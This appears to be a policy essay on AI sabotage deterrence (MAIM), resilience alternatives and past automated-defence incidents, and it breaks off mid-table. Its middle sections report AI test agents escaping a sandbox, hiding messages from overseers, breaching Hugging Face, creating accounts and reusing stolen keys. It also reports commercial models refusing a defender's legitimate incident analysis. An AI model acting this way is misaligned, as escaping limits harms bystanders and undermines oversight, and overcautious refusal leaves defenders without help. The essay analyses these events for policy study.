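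Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that this inverts Cold War logic, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first.

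Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call such sabotage preemption because they think states would see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat. But a government that sabotages a project before the project has produced a superintelligence is acting on a forecast, so many such attacks would be preventive rather than preemptive.

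Deciding when to act is also harder under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence. A country whose nuclear forces can survive an attack can wait for proof of one before retaliating. Soviet procedures, for example, required explosions on Soviet territory. Under MAIM, the clearest proof of a threat would be a working superintelligence, which might already be able to block the sabotage.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and doubt that MAIM meets any of them reliably. The table pairs their objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* with the closest replies from Hendrycks and Khoja.

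| Condition for nuclear deterrence | Objection to MAIM | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | AI advances in small steps, and no single step clearly calls for a response | Fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line, and talks can refine it |
| A visible attack | Developers can hide or disperse projects, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do | Verification can add to what spies find out |
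| A known attacker | AI can imitate another country's methods | The risk of sabotage deters a developer even if it never learns who is responsible |
| Retaliation that survives a first strike | Nobody knows whether it would survive an AI-enabled attack | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation that almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild or move | Data centres, company security and chip supply chains are all vulnerable now |
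| Weapons that stay under control | An advanced AI may escape | This danger gives other states another reason to stop the project |
| Both sides understand the rules | Governments do not yet think in these terms | Norms will change as officials grasp the stakes |

The replies about attackers and retaliation answer part of the objection. A company may avoid a risky project if it expects sabotage, even if it doesn't know who would carry it out. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want mild sabotage to serve as a warning, and a developer can't heed a warning it doesn't recognise. It will start again if it blames a ruined training run on a software fault, and the sabotage may start a second conflict if the developer blames the wrong country.

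### Recognising the right moment

A recursion may be hard to recognise because people can hand over AI research to AI systems gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that its early stages may already be visible in the crucial role AI coding agents play in building new AI. A developer could move from such assistance to research with no human involvement through many stages, none of which looked like a bid for dominance.

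Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to want to find out how destructive it would have to be. This example supports their argument only in part, because a power cut across half the country is easy to notice even if nobody knows in advance how severe it must be to bring retaliation. With AI research, governments may be unsure both where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it.

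The time available for sabotage depends on how fast a recursion would happen. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, has argued that it could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Suppose a government needs two months to notice a recursion, one to confirm it, and one to choose and carry out its sabotage. It would have eight months to spare if the recursion took a year, but would be a month too late if the recursion took three months. A government that sees a 20% chance of the faster recursion must either act before confirming it or accept a 20% risk of acting too late.

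Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that better transparency could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Earlier lines leave more time, but more ordinary research will cross them. Suppose one in 20 of a rival's large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of the real bids and 10% of the other projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be real bids. That error rate may be tolerable if the agencies only ask for an inspection, but a flag would be a poor basis for destroying a data centre.

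Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals' progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Spies can count missiles and aircraft, but Rendall and colleagues note that even an AI system's developers can assess its capabilities only imprecisely. Two governments could look at the same model and disagree about whether it threatens them.

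Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all then at RAND, concluded in an earlier commentary that MAIM would be highly unstable. Mazarr recalls that they called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They argued that each side would study the other's AI development with near-paranoid intensity, and that misunderstandings could lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence itself. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. In their view, MAIM would add rules to a contest that would otherwise have none. This is a good answer if the alternative is an unregulated race, but a weaker one if governments could reassure each other instead. A public doctrine of sabotage gives both sides a reason to expect attack and could make them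 less willing to share information.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Sabotage would have to do lasting damage, and the critics doubt it could. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could spread training across many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest data centres produce too much heat to hide underground easily, and that protecting them would take so much time and money that a developer would fall behind competitors. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right about the near future even if the critics are right about a later period, when AI might need less centralised computing power.

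Even effective sabotage might not deter a determined developer. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a country that stops its project loses roughly as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a government and having no project is worth 0. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, racing is worth 100(1 − *q*) on average, which is better than stopping unless *q* is 100%. The threat of sabotage can deter the government at lower success rates if sabotage brings further losses or stopping brings a reward.

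| Extra loss if sabotage succeeds | Value of stopping | Success rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 25 | 0 | 80% |
| 0 | 40 | 60% |
| 25 | 40 | 48% |

Hendrycks and Khoja propose changes of both kinds. A developer that ignores early sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would justify harsher measures. A developer that accepts limits could get an enforceable agreement that also restrains its rivals. In the example, a worthwhile agreement has more effect than a moderate penalty and carries less risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't stop a project, provided it pushed developers away from recursion and towards safer methods.

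A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is harder to believe when the penalty for carrying it out is harsher. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government that sabotaged an American project might therefore risk nuclear war, and it might prefer to accept the risks of an American superintelligence. If American officials expected China to reason this way, they would treat its threats as a bluff.

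The threat of sabotage could also speed up the race. Mazarr argues that a country could block an attack if it reached superintelligence before the attack came, so it has reason to hurry. Its rival knows this and has reason to strike earlier. The same problem arises in Fearon's model, where the declining side attacks because it expects to be worse off if it waits.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States threatens massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its data centres and makes it hard for China to see how far American AI has advanced. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. It would preserve a chance of decisive American victory, but would also give China strong reasons to suspect that the United States was seeking one.

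### How likely leaders are to attack

The case for MAIM depends on several claims that could be true or false separately. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, recasts it as three claims leading to two conclusions. In their joint article, Wildeford and Delaney describe three premises in terms of a leading United States and a trailing China:

- superintelligence would give its owner world domination
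- China would rather risk war than accept American domination
- the United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China

If each premise independently has a 70% chance of being true, there is about a 34% chance that all three are true, in which case deterrence could work. There is about a 15% chance that only the first two are true. In that case, China is willing to attack and the United States is unwilling to stop, so the failure of MAIM could mean war.

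Burdette and Demelash assume rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and examine how political conditions shape the risk of war. They built a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers preventive military action more broadly and reaches the same judgement about war.

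One possible reason the risk of war is low is that war would be so destructive. In Powell's model, a declining state gains nothing by attacking if war would destroy at least half of the prize. Nuclear war would almost certainly do that. Secret sabotage might destroy very little, so the risk of sabotage could be high even if the risk of war is low, provided the sabotage does not escalate.

Burdette and Demelash find that states are more likely to attack to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. This suggests that the leading country is the likelier attacker, although discussions of MAIM usually imagine a trailing country sabotaging the leader. Perhaps this is because the leader knows from experience how valuable AGI is and may expect AGI to protect it from retaliation.

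Leaders' beliefs could change these odds considerably. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the later version of this research, wrote that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Advisers who convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may lead them to take its dangers more seriously, but may also make them more willing to attack.

Wildeford and Delaney fear that governments will not take superintelligence seriously enough for MAIM to work as a deterrent. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war but also more likely to underestimate rogue AI. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over a seemingly harmless activity, but think either might take the risk if it saw clear evidence that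 the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

Governments do not yet seem close to that point. According to Mazarr, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a long competition in which widespread use of AI matters as much as having the best model. These views give both governments time to talk, but it is unclear from them how either would react to a sudden breakthrough.

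Private information adds to the uncertainty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that states have reasons to misrepresent their capabilities and resolve. A government might exaggerate its AI progress to gain influence or conceal it to avoid sabotage, and a rival would struggle to tell which it was doing.

### Resilience or strikes

Mazarr proposes a strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Since promises alone would not create enough trust, he also proposes that the United States improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI and make its society much harder to disrupt. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, with no single moment that offers total dominance. On this view, the larger dangers are more likely to come from terrorists,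 criminals and accidents, and attacking another country's data centres would do little to prevent them.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War for a similar plan. It recommends making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win or slow the AI race. Resilience would also raise the threshold for a strike, because a government would lose less by waiting.

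Both plans conflict with MAIM over whether to protect AI systems from attack. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend American AI systems so that nobody could disable them in a first strike, while Hendrycks and Khoja fear that such measures would convince rivals that a bid for dominance was under way. Both dangers are real, and which is greater probably depends on what the protection covers. Backups for hospitals and power grids would threaten nobody, but a secret underground training centre might look like preparation for a recursion, even if its owner built it only to survive an attack.

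Resilience may also not be enough. It cannot protect a country from a superintelligence that can overcome every defence, and it does not stop a rival from losing control of its own AI. The case for resilience is strongest if AI's effects build up gradually enough for defenders to respond.

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, former White House official Jacob Stokes recommends a scenario exercise on when and how American officials would try to block a Chinese AGI project. The options would range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese system. Strikes could come before China had AGI. Stokes does not call for an attack now, but he wants agencies to work out what intelligence would justify one, which facilities they would have to hit, and whether the result could be general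 war. He also wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

Some of the same report's findings weaken the case for strikes. It says AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence. That could give rivals time to steal the technology, copy it or negotiate. The report also recognises that AGI might emerge without a clear threshold, which would make it hard for officials to know whether a strike would come too late. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected that striking data centres over how China might use them in the future would be reckless.

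An exercise could still be useful if it exposed these problems before a crisis. But if news of it leaked, Chinese officials might see it as preparation for war and move important work to hidden sites. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which the two governments could use to explain such plans.

### When AI systems do the spying and sabotage

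An AI agent that spies on a rival's project could often use the same access to sabotage it. That would make it hard to distinguish spying from covert sabotage, the lowest rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. Suppose an American company finds a Chinese agent in the system that manages its training runs. The agent may be there to learn whether the company has begun a recursion, or it may be waiting for an order to corrupt the model. The company cannot safely assume the agent is only spying, and its own defensive AI may attack the agent before anyone finds out why it is there.

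Governments may also want their agents to act without waiting for approval. If a recursion could move faster than officials can respond, a government might order its agent to damage any project that showed certain signs. Such an order would be close to launch on warning, and the agent's detector would make the kinds of errors discussed earlier. Under MAIM, a person is supposed to decide when to escalate, but an agent with standing orders could move several steps up the escalation ladder before its government knew it had started.

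Secret access to an opponent's systems can give both sides false confidence. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Both would expect to win, the rival because of its hidden access and the government because its systems still seemed to work. Revealing the access could correct the government's mistake, but the government would then close it, so the rival has a reason to stay silent.

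Autonomous agents would also make blame harder to assign. Wildeford and Delaney imagine a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator, which might make attribution impossible. A rogue AI could then more easily provoke two governments into fighting each other.

AI could also help the defender, by finding software flaws before an intruder does or by comparing many weak clues about who was responsible. If these uses improve faster than AI-enabled attacks, milder forms of sabotage may stop working. A government that wanted to stop a project would have to choose between accepting it and bombing it, which is one reason Hendrycks and Khoja worry about hardening projects against sabotage.

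### Disagreements about facts and about values

Researchers could settle some of this dispute by studying how quickly AI speeds up its own development, whether inspectors can detect a large training run, and how long a developer would need to recover from sabotage. If AI's self-improvement turned out to be fast and hard to detect, MAIM would seem more urgent but be less workable, because rivals would have less chance of stopping a project in time.

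Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Two leaders might both expect a 5% chance of nuclear war from sabotage and a 30% chance of foreign domination without it, yet disagree about whether sabotage is justified because one thinks no political defeat could justify that risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States would give up a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic if it accepted MAIM. Citizens of other countries may see the United States reshaping the world in this way as domination.

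Critics and supporters also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr describe the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply the same description to the pursuit of total dominance through superintelligence, and regard sabotage as self-defence. This moral disagreement affects the risk of war because a government that sees its AI research as legitimate is more likely to retaliate when someone disrupts it. MAIM's supporters expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that MAIM will become the default, but says it will work only if the United States makes certain things clear to rivals. Until rivals accept the same norms, a government could carry out sabotage that it considers a measured warning but the other side considers an act of war.

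## What automated defences and AI agents outside their limits have done so far

Defenders have entered other people's computers for more than twenty years, usually to remove a program that was spreading too fast for its victims to handle. More recently, AI agents have left their developers' test systems and broken into other organisations' networks. These events show how often defenders made mistakes and how long they took to work out what was happening.

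### Entering other people's computers to clean them

In August 2003, an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm designed to remove another worm, Blaster, which had begun to spread a week earlier through a flaw in Windows. Welchia entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, and installed the patch that Microsoft had published in July. Its purpose was much like that of hunter/killer AI, although it followed fixed rules and could not adapt. Nobody had authorised it, including the owners of the computers it repaired.

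The repairs caused much of the damage. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explained that when too many PCs on one network downloaded the patch at once, the traffic brought the network down. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that web services nearly stopped on 50,000 PCs on the US Navy's intranet. The Navy's antivirus software had recognised Blaster and kept it out of that network, so Welchia had nothing there to remove. The Navy also had Microsoft's patch but, a month after its release, was still testing it in case it caused problems.

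Accounts of the damage differ. The Navy told IT World Canada that Welchia had affected only the unclassified part of the network and that nobody had taken the network offline. Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, cited a press report that three-quarters of the network was unusable and called it the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. The Navy contained Welchia in about two days.

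Welchia also came too late to do much good. The number of machines spreading Blaster doubled about every nine minutes in the first hours, slightly faster than the fastest case in the earlier table on decision time, but began to fall within eight hours. It then halved roughly every 12 hours for about four days, as owners patched their machines or disconnected them. Welchia appeared after most of that decline. It did not eliminate Blaster either. A year later, infected machines were still active on tens of thousands of small networks.

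Governments have since done similar work with a court's permission. Most of these operations targeted botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled from a criminal's servers. The second operation in the table removed backdoors that intruders had planted in Microsoft Exchange email servers.

| Operation | Who authorised it | Reach | What remained unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood botnet, 2011 | A federal court in Connecticut | Daily signals from infected American machines fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000 | The program started again whenever a machine rebooted, so the FBI had to keep repeating its stop command |
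| Exchange backdoors, 2021 | A federal court in Texas | Hundreds of servers in the United States | The FBI did not repair the flaws or look for other malicious programs |
| Qakbot botnet, 2023 | American courts, with police in six other countries | More than 700,000 infected computers worldwide | Criminals were distributing Qakbot again within four months |

Computers infected by the botnets were unusually easy to detect. They regularly contacted the criminals' servers for instructions, so once the FBI controlled those servers, it could see which computers were infected. Uninfected computers did not normally contact the servers, so the false alarm rate was close to zero. A rogue AI might have no central server to contact, and a defensive system would then have to distinguish it from ordinary software.

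The courts also restricted what the FBI could do. In the Coreflood case, it needed the computer owner's written consent to remove the program rather than just stop it. Such limits reduce the harm from a mistake, but getting permission takes time. The FBI announced the Exchange operation six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws, and by then intruders had been using the backdoors for weeks.

None of these operations seems to have started a conflict between governments. Microsoft had blamed the first Exchange attacks on a group backed by China, but the FBI cleaned only servers in the United States. For Qakbot, it worked with foreign police. In each case the FBI announced what it had done, so owners who noticed a change could find out who was responsible. A government that secretly released a hunter would not work with foreign police or tell foreign owners who had changed their computers.

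### One faulty update on millions of machines

A defence can cause widespread damage even when every owner has agreed to install it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed Windows computers. Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response* describes disruption at airlines, banks and retailers around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

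CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the machines that had already received it. Many could not start normally, so somebody had to fix them one at a time. The machines failed because the new detection rules referred to a 21st piece of data, while the software on them supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's automatic checks missed the mismatch, and the company sent the rules to all its customers at once instead of trying them on a small group first.

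This kind of error differs from the scattered false alarms discussed earlier because the damage comes all at once. Suppose one defence wrongly disables 1,000 machines a year, a few at a time. Another makes no scattered mistakes, but each year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending out a faulty update that disables a million machines. Both disable an average of 1,000 machines a year. The first would draw steady complaints, but the second could one day disable so many hospitals and banks that a government believes it is under attack.

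CrowdStrike had to tell the public that the crash was not a cyberattack. Its customers had good reason to believe this because they had chosen the product and could examine the faulty file. If a hunter AI had crashed the same machines while searching a rival country's networks, its owner might truthfully have called the crash an accident, but the rival would have had to take the word of a government that had just admitted to entering its networks.

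Releasing each update in stages would limit such accidents, because the owner could stop after the first few crashes. It would also slow the defence down, so an owner chasing an agent whose copies doubled every ten minutes would be tempted to skip the stages. Such a crisis is also when the owner is most likely to send out new, untested instructions.

### An OpenAI test that broke into Hugging Face

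In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see their full abilities (OpenAI, 2026). It had tried to isolate the test from the internet, but the agents got out through an internal service that supplied software packages. The company's later technical report says that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and that the research model did most of the damage.

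The dates below come from that report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff trace the activity to the test and let it continue |
| 5 July | After the package service fails, staff discover that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
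| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion has affected its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents attacking its internal systems |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
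| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and that several alerts together revealed the break-in. The agents had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its system so that a serious alert would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

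Hugging Face's own agents also sped up the investigation, analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But the commercial models the company tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Bomey and Sabin name Anthropic's Mythos as one of the models it could not use. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. A defence that depends on another company's model could fail in the same way during an attack.

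The agents moved much faster than the people trying to identify them. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several clusters (groups of linked computers). OpenAI connected the break-in to its own test nine days after the break-in began. Waiting for permission caused little of this delay. Hugging Face could clean its own machines without knowing whose agents were on them, and OpenAI could have stopped its test at any time if the people in charge had understood what was happening.

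### A true alarm that people dismissed

The alert on 27 June was correct. OpenAI's staff found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the employees on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI's published account does not give their reasoning. The warning signs were probably hard to tell from ordinary work, because agents taking a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. Uber's detector had a similar problem when the company's security staff tested its defences.

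People were right to doubt their instruments in the nuclear false alarms, but people at OpenAI checked a true alarm and underestimated it. That mistake may be more likely where staff see suspicious behaviour every day. An automatic pause would have been better in the OpenAI case. If the alarm had been false, OpenAI would have lost some test results and could have restarted the test within hours.

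OpenAI responded more strongly to the second alert. On 5 and 6 July, it shut down the compromised service, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had invented a new way to leave each other messages and had reached the internet. Some of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message system was working, and that training may have taught the model to look for such channels.

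On 19 July, after the first agents had been removed, agents running on a different research model found stored keys from the earlier break-in and used them to regain administrator access. They did not need to be copies of the first agents or share a long-term plan with them to use the keys. A hunter that deletes a rogue AI would also have to find the passwords, accounts and instructions that another system could use later.

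OpenAI's clean-up shows how thorough such a search has to be. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It also disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the dangerous family of models. Six days later, they found one more version still running. OpenAI owned the computers, knew which models it was looking for and had outside experts to help. A hunter searching a rival's network would have none of these advantages.

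### Whose agents were they?

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a suspect, and reported it to the police. The company did not know whether the agents used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model that had none. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

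The intrusion could easily have looked like the work of a hostile state. The agents took credentials for Hugging Face's private network and internal messaging system, copied private code, and hid their location by sending traffic through other people's accounts. They were trying to cheat in a test, which few investigators would have guessed from the traces they left.

A hunter AI ordered to track and delete the intruders would probably have attacked bystanders' systems first. The agents stored stolen data in an account belonging to another company's customer, relayed traffic through an application that a third organisation ran on Modal, a cloud service, and passed commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. Deleting these would have harmed uninvolved people and destroyed evidence without stopping the agents, which were running inside OpenAI.

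Hugging Face found one clue that pointed to OpenAI, the address of one of its servers. This was weak evidence on its own, because a criminal could have taken over the server and used it to hide. The evidence became stronger on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Neither company could have made this comparison alone. Two rival governments might never make one, because each would have to show the other which of its secrets it believed were stolen.

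In its message of 17 July, OpenAI asked about the safety of its own data because it did not yet know that its agents were the intruders. If a government had sent the same inquiry to a rival, and the rival had later traced the attack back to that government, the rival might reasonably conclude that the inquiry was a trick to learn how much its own investigators knew. The misunderstanding did no harm between the two companies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the companies investigated the incident together.

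### How common such incidents are

Other developers besides OpenAI also lost control of their agents during the summer of 2026. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites. Many researchers at AI companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened. Bomey and Sabin report that investigators were examining tens of thousands of security incidents, while companies had made only dozens public.

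These numbers are hard to interpret. The sources do not share a definition of an incident, which can be anything from an agent ignoring an instruction to one taking over another company's servers. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in, but its review was still under way. Nobody has published the number of test runs in which agents stayed within their limits, so it is impossible to calculate how often they exceed them.

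Many of the agents were taking cybersecurity tests, some with deliberately weakened safeguards, as security executives point out in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026). Most businesses never use agents this way. Kristin Lowery of the security company Optiv nevertheless calls the behaviour "a repeatable risk pattern" rather than a single flaw. Both views seem right. The tests encouraged agents to break into systems, so they probably exaggerate how often an ordinary office agent would do so, but they also show what such agents can do to a real company when they try.

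OpenAI reads the evidence similarly. It cites UK AI Security Institute work showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long, complicated attacks in simulated networks, and concludes that these abilities carry over to the real world. The Hugging Face case is a stronger test of this than most simulations, because the company had working defences and staff who eventually noticed. But it is only one company, and the agents reached it with credentials that users had accidentally exposed online.

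A defender's own agents are also a danger. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) showed that attackers can turn popular AI agents against the users who rely on them for defence.

### What American agencies recommend

The US government responded in October 2026 with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, the NSA and CISA. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA helps protect civilian networks. "Super intelligence" is now the government's preferred term for AI, and the document uses it for existing systems as well as the vastly superhuman kind that MAIM is about. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents.

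| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare staff and the organisation to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Check and protect the monitoring systems |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly |

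Several of the detailed recommendations would have helped OpenAI. The agencies advise developers to give agents as little access as possible, restrict how they communicate, and expect them to find and exploit weaknesses often. They also advise developers to decide in advance how to respond to particular situations and to set up automatic enforcement, including a way to block or terminate an agent quickly. These measures resemble Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers, and they act only on the developer's own agents.

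Automatic enforcement still depends on a reliable monitor. Johnson reports that the agencies warn against using only AI systems to watch and restrain other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, had told Congress that month that leading companies did almost exactly this, because their tests produce far too much data for people to read. The agencies also want executives to help decide when to pause or restart a project. Their involvement could have brought the warnings of June and July to people with authority to keep the tests closed, but requiring them to approve every pause would add another delay.

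The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. If an adversary tricks the agent into the same actions, for instance by hiding commands in a document it reads, the actions count as instructed and the event is not primarily a control incident. This distinction is useful for research, but a victim may be unable to make it. On 16 July, Hugging Face could see what the agents had done but not whether anyone had told them to do it. Whether the agents were instructed would be the most important fact for a government deciding whether to retaliate, but investigators may not establish it until late in their work.

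The practices are voluntary advice to organisations about managing their own agents. They cannot override the laws against unauthorised access, so they do not permit anyone to pursue an agent onto other people's computers. When an agent has reached somebody else's system, the relevant practices are to coordinate with the affected parties and notify the government. OpenAI and Hugging Face solved their case in roughly this way. This approach would work less well if the affected party were a foreign military that preferred not to admit the intrusion, or if the agent were spreading faster than its developer could find the right people to call.

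Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA had learned of intrusions across government and critical infrastructure and was urging tighter access controls and "advance authorization". Staff who already have permission to isolate a machine save the two hours that the cloud company in the earlier example spends reaching its executives and lawyers. If the permission also covered deletion on foreign servers, it would come close to launch on warning.

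Responsibility is less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Its list of future work includes clarifying the roles of a model's developers, the companies that deploy it and its users. Until they agree on these roles, two organisations could each assume the other will stop an agent, or both could try to stop it at once without telling each other.

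### Why these cases do not test deterrence

Deterrence works when a target knows about a threat and chooses to hold back because of it. The Blaster and Welchia worms could not make that choice. The criminals behind Qakbot could have stopped after losing a network of 700,000 computers, but they or others were using the malware again within months. Nobody knows, though, how many criminals have given up, or never started, because they expected the police to dismantle whatever they built.

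OpenAI's agents are harder to classify. They planned, shared information and looked for new routes when somebody blocked the old ones. OpenAI says all the evidence shows they were "hyperfocused" on solving their test, which measured whether they could break into systems, not whether a threat of deletion would restrain them. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show whether they would ignore such a threat or had never considered it. It is also weak evidence of whether an agent that expected deletion would attack first, as in Saklakov's model.

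Hugging Face lost relatively little by waiting to find out who was responsible, because it could recover. It closed the flaws, rebuilt its machines and replaced its credentials, and it found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models its users download. A power company that expected to lose control of its grid within 13 hours would have much stronger reasons to strike back at the first address it found. In the Hugging Face case, that address might have belonged to a bystander.

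## What people and language models do in simulated crises

A government attacked by AI agents might have to decide whether to strike back before it knows who controls them. Researchers have studied such decisions by asking officials and analysts to act out a crisis. Others have had language models play national leaders, because models can play many more games than people have time for.

### Twenty-six deaths and no known attacker

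In 2025, four groups of 11 to 14 people took part in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, part of its Infinite Potential series. They played senior US officials advising the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
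| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The story begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries are reporting similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have taken over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

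The response players wanted depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move before China could act elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, a wrong guess would have ruled out the right response.

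Players also worried about what might come next. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. This fear can change a decision without any new evidence about who is responsible. Suppose officials suspect either China or a rogue AI and have three options, with these payoffs:

| Response | If China attacked | If a rogue AI attacked |
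|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | −20 | −100 |
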